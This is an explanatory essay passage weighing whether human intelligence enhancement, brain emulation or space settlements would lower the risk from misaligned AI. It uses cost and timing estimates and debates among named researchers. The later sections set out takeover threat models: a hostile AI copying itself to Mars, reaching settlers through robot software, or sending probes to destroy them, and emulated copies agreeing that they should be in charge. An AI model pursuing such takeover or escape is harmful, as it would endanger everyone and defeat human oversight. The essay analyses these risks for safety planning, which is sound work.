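The other reason Yudkowsky and Soares give for enhancing people is that enhanced people would still have human brains and emotions. AI companies hope that AI will solve alignment, which would require people to trust an AI smart enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think modestly enhanced humans would be much easier to trust, though they accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab. They recommend starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and giving them a well-designed institution to work in.

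Yudkowsky and Soares also say that enhancement would not let us survive an AI race, because the researchers would need years or decades. They think the first step is to shut down the AI companies. Even then, they are very uncertain whether enhancement would work, and they want governments to pursue other approaches too.

### The case for enhancement

Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025) supports enhancement more generally. He assumes it would be available to everybody, so some enhanced people would work on AI instead of alignment.

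Benson-Tilsen starts with a test that Bostrom and Ord devised in *The Reversal Test* (2006) to detect an irrational preference for the way things are. Anyone who thinks that raising human intelligence would be bad should consider whether lowering it would also be bad. If they think it would, they need to explain why the present level is the best one. Benson-Tilsen thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that the present level is very unlikely to be ideal. He concludes that more intelligence would probably reduce the risk, though he admits this isn't really a proof.

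Bostrom and Ord consider several reasons why it might be best to keep intelligence at its current level. One is that evolution may have already found the best level. They reply that evolution favoured having descendants over human welfare, and that some old constraints have gone. Larger brains needed more food and made birth dangerous, but most people now have enough to eat and access to caesareans. Another reason is that the change might be too disruptive. They answer with a story in which a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and a permanent gene therapy restores people to normal. Years later the poison disappears, so people would become smarter than before. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back to prevent this.

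The reversal test is weaker support for strong enhancement than it first appears. Bostrom and Ord say it gives a less definite answer for very large changes, and 30 to 50 IQ points is very large. Steve Clarke argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) that the test applies in fewer situations than they thought. The test also does not answer someone who thinks that lower intelligence would reduce the risk from AI, for example by delaying AGI for a century. That person may value intelligence for other reasons, but does not have to explain why the present level is ideal for AI safety.

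Benson-Tilsen next argues that achieving something good takes more ideas than causing a disaster. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Likewise, building an AI that kills everyone is easier than building one that benefits humanity. People who want a powerful AI of any kind can learn from many failed attempts, whereas people who want a safe superintelligence may have only one chance. They have to understand the problem in advance, so extra intelligence should help them more.

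He also expects enhancement to reduce the demand for AGI. If millions of geniuses were curing cancer and inventing cheap energy, people would have less reason to gamble on AI doing it. This argument has weakened as AI has improved. AI systems are already producing major scientific results, so the geniuses would have to compete with a cheap product that companies already sell.

Finally, he expects smarter AI researchers to recognise the danger more easily. Today's researchers can dismiss a critic as someone who doesn't understand AI, but that would be harder if many obviously more capable people were warning them. One reader pointed out that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, but almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI, and gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who doesn't. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question and said he was still thinking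 it through, but guessed that enhancement would be very valuable anyway. The reader's observation suggests that intelligence alone rarely makes people prioritise the problem, although much higher intelligence might still help.

### The case against enhancement

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen tries to argue himself out of his position. He does not believe every argument he lists, but says some give him real pause.

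He distinguishes large training runs, which mostly scale up proven ideas, from more theoretical research into new ways of building AI. The theoretical research depends more on difficult ideas, so enhanced people would speed it up more than they would speed up training runs. It is also much harder to regulate, because inspectors can find a data centre by its chips and electricity use, but a few brilliant people with ordinary computers could discover a far more efficient training method without anyone noticing.

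Making people smarter would probably speed up regulation less than AI research. Supporters of regulation already know how to explain the danger, but they need time to persuade millions of people, and politicians need time to negotiate. Doubling everyone's intelligence would not make either task twice as fast. Enhanced researchers might therefore advance AI faster than governments could regulate it.

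Alignment research may also gain less from smarter people than AI research would. AI researchers can divide their work into many experiments and quickly see what succeeds. Alignment researchers cannot yet experiment on the superintelligence they worry about, and each must understand many reasons why earlier ideas failed. Benson-Tilsen therefore suspects that alignment needs a few extremely intelligent people, while AI research also benefits from many who are somewhat more intelligent than average. If so, the 5 to 7 points from ordinary embryo selection could help AI research and do little for alignment.

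Enhancement could also start a race to build AGI. AI companies might hurry to build it before enhanced rivals could replace or stop them. A government that saw another country enhancing its children might turn to AGI to avoid falling behind. The countries and parents most willing to ignore objections to enhancement might also be the most willing to ignore objections to AGI.

His most general worry is that people would become more capable without becoming wiser. He compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. In part 1 he replied that judgement and good values also require understanding, so they would benefit from intelligence. That is partly true, but companies can select only for what they can measure, and nobody has a test of wisdom as reliable as an IQ test.

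### Which arguments need long timelines?

The strongest arguments on both sides concern what enhanced adults would do, so they matter little if AGI arrives before about 2050. Some of the harm could come earlier. A government could react to a rival's enhancement programme as soon as it heard of it, and a bitter argument about designer babies could draw political attention away from AI. Research on interfaces could also help AI developers. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that if scientists partly worked out how the brain represents knowledge, AI developers might use the discovery before biologists could finish their work.

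Even with long timelines, whether enhancement reduces the risk depends heavily on whether AI development is paused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at today's pace AGI would take 30 more years of research and alignment would take 60. Enhanced adults appear after 25 years and double the speed of both. AGI then arrives after 27.5 years and a solution to alignment after 42.5, so enhancement only brings the disaster forward. Now suppose that governments prevent AGI from being built until 50 years from now. Alignment would then be solved ten years too late without enhancement, but 7.5 years before AGI with it.

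The second case depends on the governments being able to restrain enhanced AI researchers as well as ordinary ones. Enhancement makes the pause more useful but may make it harder to maintain, because a treaty enforced by counting chips would not stop a theoretical breakthrough. This is a good reason to have effective limits on AI before the first enhanced generation grows up. Benson-Tilsen's earlier argument that starting sooner is worthwhile even when success is decades away applies here only if such limits are likely, or if AGI turns out to be much harder than expected.

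### Who would be enhanced, and who would decide?

NPR reports that embryo screening costs as much as $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. Testing may become much cheaper, as DNA sequencing has, but IVF costs about $15,000 in the United States and has hardly become cheaper in 25 years, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. IVF also requires weeks of hormones and minor surgery. Making it free, as Israel already does, would remove the cost to parents but not the physical burden. In Germany and Britain the obstacle is the law, which prohibits choosing embryos by predicted IQ, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Should we regulate or ban embryo selection based on IQ?*.

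The scores also work best for people of European ancestry, because most of the genetic data come from them. In the American part of the recent test, the commercial score kept about 66% of its predictive effect for African Americans and 59% for East Asian Americans, though the samples were small. At 66%, a 7.3-point gain would shrink to about 4.8 points. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) fear a society divided into genetic haves and have-nots.

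Unequal access to enhancement could affect whether AI is effectively regulated. Benson-Tilsen argues that if everyone has access, the majority who want AI regulated become better able to enforce their wishes. If only a rich minority has access, that minority may become better at avoiding regulation. But wide access means that nobody can choose what enhanced people work on. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan for a small team of altruists would give more control over this, but it would also concentrate enormous ability in a few people. Benson-Tilsen thinks that restricting access would be largely unworkable and would justifiably cause conflict.

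People enhanced before birth to work on alignment could not have consented to that plan. A government that created them for this work would be tempted to force them to do it, and Benson-Tilsen warns that a regime willing to force enhancement on people might also force them to work on AGI. Parents can also put pressure on enhanced children. James Tabery, a bioethicist at the University of Utah, told NPR that parents who had paid for a clever child might blame the child for doing badly at school.

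Enhanced people might also develop different values from everyone else, even if nobody edited their values directly. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a first generation who faced persecution could become reckless or selfish, and that a close-knit group used to being the smartest people around might all make the same mistake about AI. Unenhanced people might stop believing that their choices mattered. Benson-Tilsen thinks gifted children in a large community, with good schools and friends, would be less likely to want to upend the world alone. That would depend on how their parents and teachers treated them.

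## Would uploading human minds reduce the risk?

An emulation of an adult's brain could start work as soon as it ran properly, whereas genetically enhanced researchers would need about 20 years to grow up. The emulation's owner could also copy it like any other program. Supporters hope that emulations of trusted people would solve alignment, supervise AI, or even grow into a superintelligence that cared about humans.

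An emulation has to reproduce the processes in a person's brain, not just imitate the person convincingly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation could recall the memory or report that it had none, because it would reproduce the brain processes that led to the diary. To build one, scientists would have to scan the brain's wiring and learn the rules by which its cells act and change.

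### Scanning the wiring

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, joined at roughly 170 trillion synapses. To map them, scientists preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting map of connections is called a connectome.

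A cubic millimetre of brain contains 10^15 cubes that are 10 nanometres across. At one byte per cube, images of a whole human brain (about 1.2 million cubic millimetres) would take up 1.2 × 10^21 bytes, which is about a billion one-terabyte hard drives. At 100 bits per synapse, the finished map would fit on about 2,000 of those drives.

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that 20 electron microscopes would need about five years to photograph a mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so the same microscopes would need about 12,000 years. Newer methods are faster. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to about 20 times its normal size, which makes synapses visible under cheaper light microscopes. Google's PATHFINDER software reduces the human work of correcting neuron traces about 80-fold. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from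 about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on small animals, but mapping a human connectome for $1 billion would require about one cent per neuron.

A map of the brain's wiring may also leave out too much. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a debate about a plan for rapid uploading, one participant argues that a scan must measure the density of dozens of kinds of protein in each neuron's membrane, because these affect how the neuron responds. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the brain has only a few hundred types of neuron and that a cell's shape reveals its type, which would make the task easier. Electron microscopes show little about the membrane proteins, but expansion microscopy can show more, because scientists can wash the swollen tissue with dyes that light up particular proteins.

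### Learning how neurons change

Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal within a few milliseconds. They know much less about how synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and how some disappear and new ones form over days and weeks. An emulation without these changes might hold a conversation for a minute, but it could not learn anything from it.

These changes are hard to study because a detailed scan destroys the tissue, so it can't show the same synapse before and after. Even the best recordings from living brains cover only about half the neurons of a tiny worm, or about a million of a mouse's 70 million. Zanichelli and colleagues want to study small animals first, learn how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, and then apply what they learn to brains too large to record.

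Another approach is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen moment and measure what has changed. If each measurement cost $100, a million would cost $100 million and 100 million would cost $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation would need, because the full rules for even one type of neuron haven't been worked out.

### What have worms, flies and mice shown?

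| | Neurons | Wiring traced, at least roughly | Best models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All | Basic movement |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Small pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0.0001% of the brain | Whole brain, with guessed wiring |

Biologists published the connectome of the worm C. elegans, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986, but they still have no faithful emulation of it. Schons blames this mainly on missing recordings, since a crawling worm twists too much for current software to follow its neurons. His explanation is plausible, but the forty-year delay shows how much work can remain after the wiring is known.

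Progress on flies has been faster. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole fly brain from its connectome. They gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in a real fly. But most of the model's neurons were silent, and it could not reproduce learning, flight or courtship.

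In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed 91% accuracy in behaviour. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objected that Eon had at first published a video without data, and asked how the model could control a body when it seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for careful definitions and agreed tests of success.

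By then, scientists had mapped the part that Eon's model lacked. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* covers both the brain and the nerve cord of one male fly, about 166,700 neurons according to Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*. After the map's wider release in September 2026, programmers posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the videos did not show the connectome turning what the fly saw into what it did. The Beat Saber programmer had trained the system on one song, and it failed on others. Machine learning produced much of the behavior that viewers credited to the fly.

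The largest attempt so far shows that size alone proves little. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120th of real speed. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual neurons.

### When could a human emulation arrive?

Schons thinks scientists could build an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years. He guesses that if this succeeds, the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and the first human one would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it as late as the 2090s.

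He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because scientists would have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would be enough for much medical research, but nobody could choose it for its good character or its knowledge of alignment. Emulating a particular trusted person would take even longer.

The timing formula implies that speeding up brain emulation would almost never matter if the critical period comes within a few years. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so training scientists and building laboratories would also take years, even with a large donation.

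AGI could do much of the thinking, but some physical work would remain. Growing neurons and testing the rules derived from them would take three to twelve months, because each batch needs one to three months to mature. Scanning a mouse brain and checking its emulation would take another two to four months, and scanning a person would take two to four more. The total is seven to twenty months, or perhaps six if simulations could replace most of the experiments and everything worked the first time. If AI companies kept going as usual, they would probably have much more capable AI by then.

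### How much would an emulation cost to run?

An emulation has to keep the state of every synapse in fast memory. At about 20 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses need roughly 3.5 petabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need about 40,000 of them. If the emulation's makers could delete the weakest synapses without changing the person, 10,000 chips might be enough. At $2 per chip per hour, running one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

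It also could not run much faster than a biological brain. A detailed model updates its neurons every 100 microseconds of brain time, so to run at *N* times human speed, the chips have to finish each update in

100/*N* microseconds

With 20,000 chips, the calculations for one update would take about 11 microseconds. Running at five times human speed would leave 9 microseconds for the chips to exchange messages. At ten times human speed, the calculations alone would take too long.

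If an emulation ran at five times human speed and cost $40,000 an hour, each hour of its thinking would cost $8,000, about 40 times as much as hiring an expert at $200. AI would be even cheaper than the expert, so companies wouldn't give up on AGI in favor of emulations. But a frightened government could afford to emulate a few exceptional people. Running 50 emulations for a year would cost about $18 billion, and each could do five years of thinking in that time. This would speed up reasoning in which every step depends on the last, which hiring more people can't do.

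Later emulations might also need much less computing power. In 2020, the researcher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations a second were probably enough to match the brain's abilities, hundreds of times fewer than a detailed emulation would need. One way to get closer to that figure would be to train an ordinary neural network to imitate the emulation. But the network might reproduce a person's answers for a few seconds without reproducing how their beliefs change over a year, which is what matters if the person is supposed to do research or hold power.

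### What would emulations add to AI safety?

The most ambitious hope is to start with a trustworthy emulation and gradually make it superintelligent. The first version would already have human values, whereas developers have to train values into an AI. But even small changes in brain chemistry can alter someone's personality, and superintelligence would require far larger changes. Engineers might find these harder to understand than changes to an AI they had designed. They would also start later than their competitors, with a slower and more expensive system.

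Scientists could instead study an emulation as a working example of human values. The need for one is smaller because they can already interview living people, and language models have learned a great deal about morality from human writing. But an AI can describe kindness accurately without being kind, and a brain scan might show how people come to care about one another. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who favours mapping brain wiring, is interested in the circuits behind innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. Research on these circuits could be useful even if nobody completed an emulation, but AI developers would need it before they built a superintelligence.

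### Why does the value depend on a pause?

All these uses require emulations to arrive while people can still decide what happens with AI. Without a pause, AI would probably be far ahead by the time emulations arrived, so nearly all the value comes from scenarios where AI development halts globally. Even then, faster progress on emulation helps only if the halt would otherwise have ended just before the first emulation was ready.

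Suppose governments stop AI development at the point where AGI can help build emulations, and the work takes *T* months. If the halt has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, finishing *d* months sooner matters with a probability of about

*h* × *d* × *e*^(−*hT*)

This is highest when *h* = 1/*T*, meaning that the halt lasts about as long as the work on average. Even then, with *T* = 12 and *d* = 0.3, it is only 0.9%. A reasonable guess is that $100 million spent today would gain only 0.3 months, because AGI would redo most of the earlier research anyway.

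Most halts would not be so conveniently timed, so take 0.3% as the average. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a world where such a halt happens and emulations are useful, and that having them in time would remove 10 percentage points of risk. The $100 million then reduces the total risk by

0.3% × 1% × 10 points = 0.0003 percentage points

These inputs are little better than guesses, and the most important is the assumption that AGI does most of the research after the halt begins. If governments stopped AI before AGI existed, scientists would have to do the work themselves over decades, and early funding could save years instead of days. For example, suppose a halt begins in 2028 and has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, and funders bring emulation forward from 2050 to 2047. The chance that this matters is about 5%. The case for emulation is therefore much stronger if the halt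 is early and long than if it is short and starts at the last moment.

Supporters of emulation also argue that ordinary scientists in such a world could run the same tests on a real mouse and an emulated one to see whether they behave alike. They could then repeat this with a monkey before trying a person. Alignment researchers have no comparable way to practise on a superintelligence, and people who enhance embryos have to wait decades for results. This is a real advantage, but it depends on the tests detecting the errors that matter, and tests on mice can't show whether an emulated person would keep a promise.

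### Could partial emulations help AI developers?

The main danger of this research, which Bostrom discussed in *Superintelligence* (2014), is that work on emulation might lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person. He feared that neuromorphic AI could be less safe than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch. He also pointed out that emulations would not remove the danger from AI, because superintelligent AI would probably still arrive after them and people would have to live through two transitions. He thought emulation would appeal most to someone who was very pessimistic about alignment, fairly relaxed about neuromorphic AI and the second transition, and convinced that emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time.

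Some opponents now argue that emulation research is harmful until it almost completely succeeds, because scientists would learn to reproduce parts of the brain long before they could reproduce all of it, and AI developers could use those parts. For example, if a laboratory emulated a mouse's cortex well enough that the emulation could learn, someone else could make a version a thousand times larger and train it on human tasks. That system would have some of the brain's ability to learn but would lack a person's reasons to be kind. Companies would probably pay for such research, since one called Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million to look for the brain's "core algorithm".

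Scientists who don't know how a neuron changes over several hours may use machine learning to fill the gap. Finding something that works is much easier than finding what the human brain does, so each gap filled this way could make the system more capable but less human. A secret project would struggle to keep its discoveries from AI developers until it finished, because it would need thousands of workers and many years, and some of those workers would leave and take what they knew to other jobs.

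The past offers some reassurance. Neuroscience inspired the first artificial neural networks and influenced the ones that recognise images, but has contributed very little to AI in the past decade. Suppose that it accounts for 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant neuroscience. Spending that much on emulation would then bring AI forward by

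3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

Less favourable assumptions give about four days. One of these assumptions is a 20% chance per decade that a neuroscience discovery speeds up AI by five years.

McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by 1 percentage point. If so, losing 0.8 days of research adds about 0.002 points, roughly seven times the 0.0003 points that the same $100 million would remove. Neither figure is reliable enough to settle the matter, but they show that a small spillover doesn't justify a project if its expected benefit is even smaller.

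Opponents also think the historical average is misleading. AI developers may have taken little from neuroscience because neuroscientists had not yet learned much that was useful to them, and a project that came close to emulating a person would have learned much more. Supporters reply that AI companies are making rapid progress without help from neuroscience, so the spillover makes little difference unless governments stop them. But emulation is most useful during such a pause, when a new learning method from a neuroscience laboratory could also be very dangerous because inspectors who count chips would not notice it.

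The danger depends on what scientists study. Byrnes thinks AI developers would learn little about how the cortex learns from a complete map of a mouse brain, because laboratories have already studied small pieces of cortex in great detail and a map shows only one moment. It would reveal more about the thousands of unusual cell groups deeper in the brain that produce innate drives. His opponents answer that publishing such a map would still make partial emulations easier to build. Mapping innate drives looks like the safer investment, and it might help with alignment even if nobody ever emulated a person. A useful emulation would also require the rules of learning, which are the most dangerous part to publish.

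### Would it be the same person?

Anyone who volunteered would have to let scientists destroy their brain, with no guarantee that the emulation would be sane. If the emulation's rules of learning were slightly wrong, it might sound normal for an hour but gradually become more reckless or stop forming new ideas. If the scan missed some chemical involved in fear, the emulation might calmly approve a plan that would have horrified the original person.

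Short tests would not reveal slow changes in an emulation. If a change appeared only after six months of the emulation's own time, an emulation running at five times human speed would take more than a month to reach it. The operators could limit drift by restarting each emulation from a tested snapshot every evening, but the emulation would then forget the day's work. A copy that lasted a few minutes would add little to what AI can already do. One that lasted several months could do serious research, but it would need accurate rules for how the brain learns, which scientists find hardest to obtain.

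Even a perfect copy might not deserve much trust. The original person never lived inside a computer, thought five times as fast as their friends or had the power to edit their own mind. People have long experience of judging one another's character, but not under those conditions. Developers could inspect an emulation's internal workings more closely than a living person's, as they can with an AI, but they might not understand what they saw.

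Copying an emulation also copies its flaws. If only one of ten emulations became dangerous, the other nine could watch it. But ten copies of the same person might fail in the same way at the same time, or agree that they should be in charge. Emulating several people with different views would reduce this problem, but each person would need a separate scan.

### What would people owe to emulations?

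A failed emulation might suffer without being able to say so. Mineault is confident that today's virtual flies are not conscious, which is reasonable given how simple they are. It will be harder to be confident that a detailed emulation of a mouse isn't conscious, and harder still with an emulated person whose speech doesn't work. Sandberg, who has written about the ethics of emulation, suggests assuming that an emulation can feel whatever the original animal could, unless there is good evidence that it can't. Under that principle, scientists would have to give an emulated mouse something like the pain relief they give a real one.

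Developing emulations could cause a great deal of suffering before one worked. If engineers ran 1,000 faulty versions of a person for a week each, together they would live through about 19 years, perhaps confused or terrified. Training a copy that needs less computing power could require running the emulation through years of experience to record its reactions. The volunteer could agree to this beforehand, and every copy would remember agreeing, but a copy might reasonably change its mind once it knew what the experience was like.

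Success would bring different problems. An emulation would cost far more to develop than to copy, so if hardware became cheap, an emulation's owner could make money by selling the labour of thousands of copies. No country has a law that settles whether switching off an emulation is killing, or whether resetting it each evening ends a life. The safety plans depend on being able to test, copy, reset and stop emulations at will, so these questions would be difficult to avoid. Giving emulations the right to refuse would remove some of that control, but denying them that right would mean forcing them to work on alignment, and would give them a good reason to turn against whoever was running them.

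## Would a settlement in space survive a hostile AI?

People who want to settle other planets often say that humanity needs a backup, a settlement that could carry on without Earth if a disaster killed everyone here. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, calls Mars "life insurance of life collectively". According to the Deccan Herald, he sees a race to make Mars self-sufficient before a nuclear war, a meteor or a slow decline ends civilisation on Earth.

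In 2012, Musk explained his Mars plan to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, at SpaceX's factory. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023). In the New York Times' version, retold by Gizmodo, Hassabis said the plan would work only if superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars.

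Musk held on to the idea. A Vanity Fair article summarised in Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* describes Mars as his "bolt-hole" in case AI turns on humanity. In 2023 he told Isaacson that getting there had become far more urgent.

### When does a backup work?

Suppose that Earth and Mars each have a 10% chance of a fatal disaster this century. If the disasters are independent, the chance that both worlds fall is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If Mars always falls when Earth does, the chance stays at 10%, and the settlement has made no difference. In general, the chance of losing both is

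*p* × *c*

where *p* is the chance that Earth falls and *c* is the chance that the settlement falls too if Earth does. For an asteroid, *c* is close to zero once the settlement can manage alone.

Toby Ord thinks *c* is close to 1 for misaligned AI. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he writes that disease, war and tyranny are somewhat correlated across planets, but that misaligned AGI is "almost completely correlated", so if it affects one planet it will probably affect them all. He groups it with vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at nearly the speed of light. His 10% estimate for AI is more than half of the roughly one-in-six chance he gives to all existential catastrophes this century, so a settlement that survived everything except AI would leave most of that risk in place.

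In Practical Ethics' *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, Anders Sandberg accepts that a malevolent AI is unlikely to leave one world alone, but he thinks a second world would still be valuable because it would survive other disasters and could send help. A participant in a debate on Arbital's *Establishing a permanent off-Earth colony would be a useful way to mitigate existential risk* judged a colony about as useful against AI as "a warm scarf".

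### Could settlers keep an AI out?

Ord's claim is most open to challenge where the threat travels as information. A hostile AI can transmit a copy of itself to Mars, but somebody or something on Mars has to receive the copy and run it. Some settlers might leave Earth to get away from such an AI, and they could ban incoming signals or do without advanced computers. Only one settlement would have to succeed. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of keeping the AI out, the chance that at least one did would be 89%.

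The settlements' chances of survival are probably not independent, because a superintelligence that found a way round one settlement's precautions could probably use it on the others. Settlers might struggle to block its signals, since even totalitarian states failed to stop people listening to foreign radio. Keeping the AI out from the beginning may be harder still. Isaacson describes Musk's hope of using AI to run robots on Mars, and a settlement short of workers would have good reason to use them for everything from mining to repairing the air supply. If those robots ran on software from Earth, the AI would already be on Mars.

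A hostile AI could send machines to attack the settlement. Probes don't need food, air or a return trip, so reaching a settlement should be much easier for an AI that can kill everyone on Earth than building it was for people. The settlement would also be fragile. People on Earth can survive outside a damaged building, but settlers would die within minutes if their dome lost pressure.

Settlers on Mars might see an attack coming, since a spacecraft takes months to get there and is hard to hide against a cold sky. But they would need telescopes to spot it and weapons that could stop it, and a settlement that gave up advanced technology to keep the AI out would have neither.

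### How much would distance help?

| Destination | One-way delay for a signal | Journey with existing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | About six months |
| Pluto | About 5 hours | Over nine years |
| Nearest star beyond the Sun | 4.2 years | About 75,000 years |

Mars is months away by spacecraft. That delay might save settlers from an AI that was still weak and had to act quickly, but not from one that already controlled Earth and could take its time. Settling on Pluto would add a few years to the delay, but sunlight there is more than a thousand times weaker than on Earth, so a settlement would depend on nuclear power and could not easily replace broken equipment.

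Other stars look safer, and one reader of Sandberg's essay who dismissed Mars as a refuge thought interstellar settlers would be genuinely safer. However, the settlers would be in a race with faster machines. Suppose they travel to a star *D* light-years away at speed *v*, and the AI later sends a probe at speed *u*, with both speeds given as fractions of the speed of light. The probe arrives first unless the settlers leave at least

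*D* × (1/*v* − 1/*u*)

years before it. For a star 10 light-years away, with settlers travelling at 5% of the speed of light and a probe at 10%, they need a head start of 100 years. For a star 20 light-years away, they need 200 years. Going further therefore makes the race harder to win, unless the AI doesn't know or care where they went.

Whether a settlement would survive depends on the AI's goals. An AI that wanted as much matter and energy as possible would send machines to every star it could reach, and would eventually find the settlers even if it had not known about them. An AI with limited aims might ignore them. The Sentinelese, who live on a small island in the Indian Ocean and reject visitors, could not defeat a modern navy, but they have survived largely because nobody powerful badly wants their island. Even an indifferent AI might kill settlers inside the solar system, for example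 by surrounding the Sun with solar panels and leaving Mars dark and frozen.

An AI might also attack settlers out of caution, since they could one day build a rival superintelligence. The settlers probably can't defend themselves without advanced AI of their own, but having it would make them worth attacking.

Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 70% chance that a hostile AI would try to take everything and always destroy the settlement, and a 30% chance that it would be indifferent to the settlement and destroy it half the time. Then *c*, the overall chance that it destroys the settlement, is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone would fall to 8.5%. That reduction would be very valuable if the settlement already existed, but the settlement would not prevent an AI catastrophe, because nearly everyone alive would still die.

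### How soon could a settlement manage without Earth?

For years Musk gave very early dates for Mars. He had planned to send five uncrewed Starships, SpaceX's largest rockets, in 2026 and people in 2028, but in February 2026 he said the first flights were about five to seven years away (SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*). He also announced in a post that SpaceX would first build a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, while one on Mars would take more than twenty (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away*, 2026). He chose the Moon because SpaceX could learn from its mistakes faster there. Ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two, but they can leave for Mars only every 26 months and take about six months to arrive (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Abandons Mars Priority*, 2026).

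By December, Musk hoped Starship would land on the Moon in late 2028 and, uncrewed, on Mars in five or six years (Kommersant, *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет*, 2026). Starship has reached orbit but must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can carry out either mission (Jones, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, 2026). NASA wants astronauts back on the Moon's surface by the end of 2028, though its head, Jared Isaacman, has acknowledged a range of challenges (Aviation Week, *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans*, 2026).

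A base that depends on regular supplies from Earth is no use as a backup. If Earth fell, the settlers would survive only until an essential part wore out that they couldn't replace. They would need to make their own medicines, pumps, solar panels and probably computer chips, each of which depends on thousands of other products. Falk (2025) notes in *Book Review* that Musk estimates a self-sustaining city on Mars would need a million people, and that he has suggested this many might live there by 2050. If the first people arrived in 2034, there would be about eight launch windows before 2050. Around 125,000 people would have to leave in each window, which would take 1,250 ships with 100 passengers each, not counting cargo.

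The second half of this century seems a reasonable guess for when a space settlement could need nothing from Earth, and it could easily take longer. Nobody has built a self-supporting town even in Antarctica, which has breathable air and plentiful water. If the critical period begins within a few years, such a settlement will come far too late, and it would still come too late if superintelligence were delayed until 2040.

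AI could make a self-sufficient settlement possible sooner by designing equipment and running robot factories. But an AI able to build a complete industrial economy on Mars could do the same on Earth, where the work is much easier. By the time it could build people a refuge, it would probably already be able to cause the catastrophe they wanted to escape.

### Refuges on Earth

A refuge is an isolated settlement, on Earth or off it, meant to survive a global catastrophe. An underground town in a remote region could be ready decades before a city on Mars and would have air, water and gravity from the start. Even after a nuclear war, most of Earth would be easier to live on than Mars.

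Nick D and Rob S began *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019) on opposite sides of the question and tried to agree on an answer. They compared a refuge on Earth with one on Mars, each for 4,000 families, or about 16,000 people. On Earth, the structure would cost roughly $1 billion if priced like a very large office building, plus equipment for food, energy and medicine. For Mars, they scaled down Musk's range of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a million people, which gave $1.6 billion to $160 billion for transport alone. This scaling favors Mars, because a city that needs a million people to support itself can't simply shrink to 16,000.

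The advocate of space settlement eventually agreed that refuges on Earth should come first. Late in the collaboration, though, the advocate of those refuges noticed one argument for space. A government could easily close an underground town to save money, but bringing thousands of people home from Mars would be very expensive.

A refuge on Earth would also be a safer place to make mistakes. In 1991, eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a three-acre complex of greenhouses in Arizona, for two years. Bacteria in the rich soil used up oxygen, which fell from 20.9% of the air to 14.5% over 16 months, until some of the people had trouble climbing stairs and doing simple sums. A team outside pumped in more oxygen, which nobody could have done on Mars. Sandberg points out that technology for Mars could also help on Earth, since a reliable sealed habitat would make an excellent refuge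 here.

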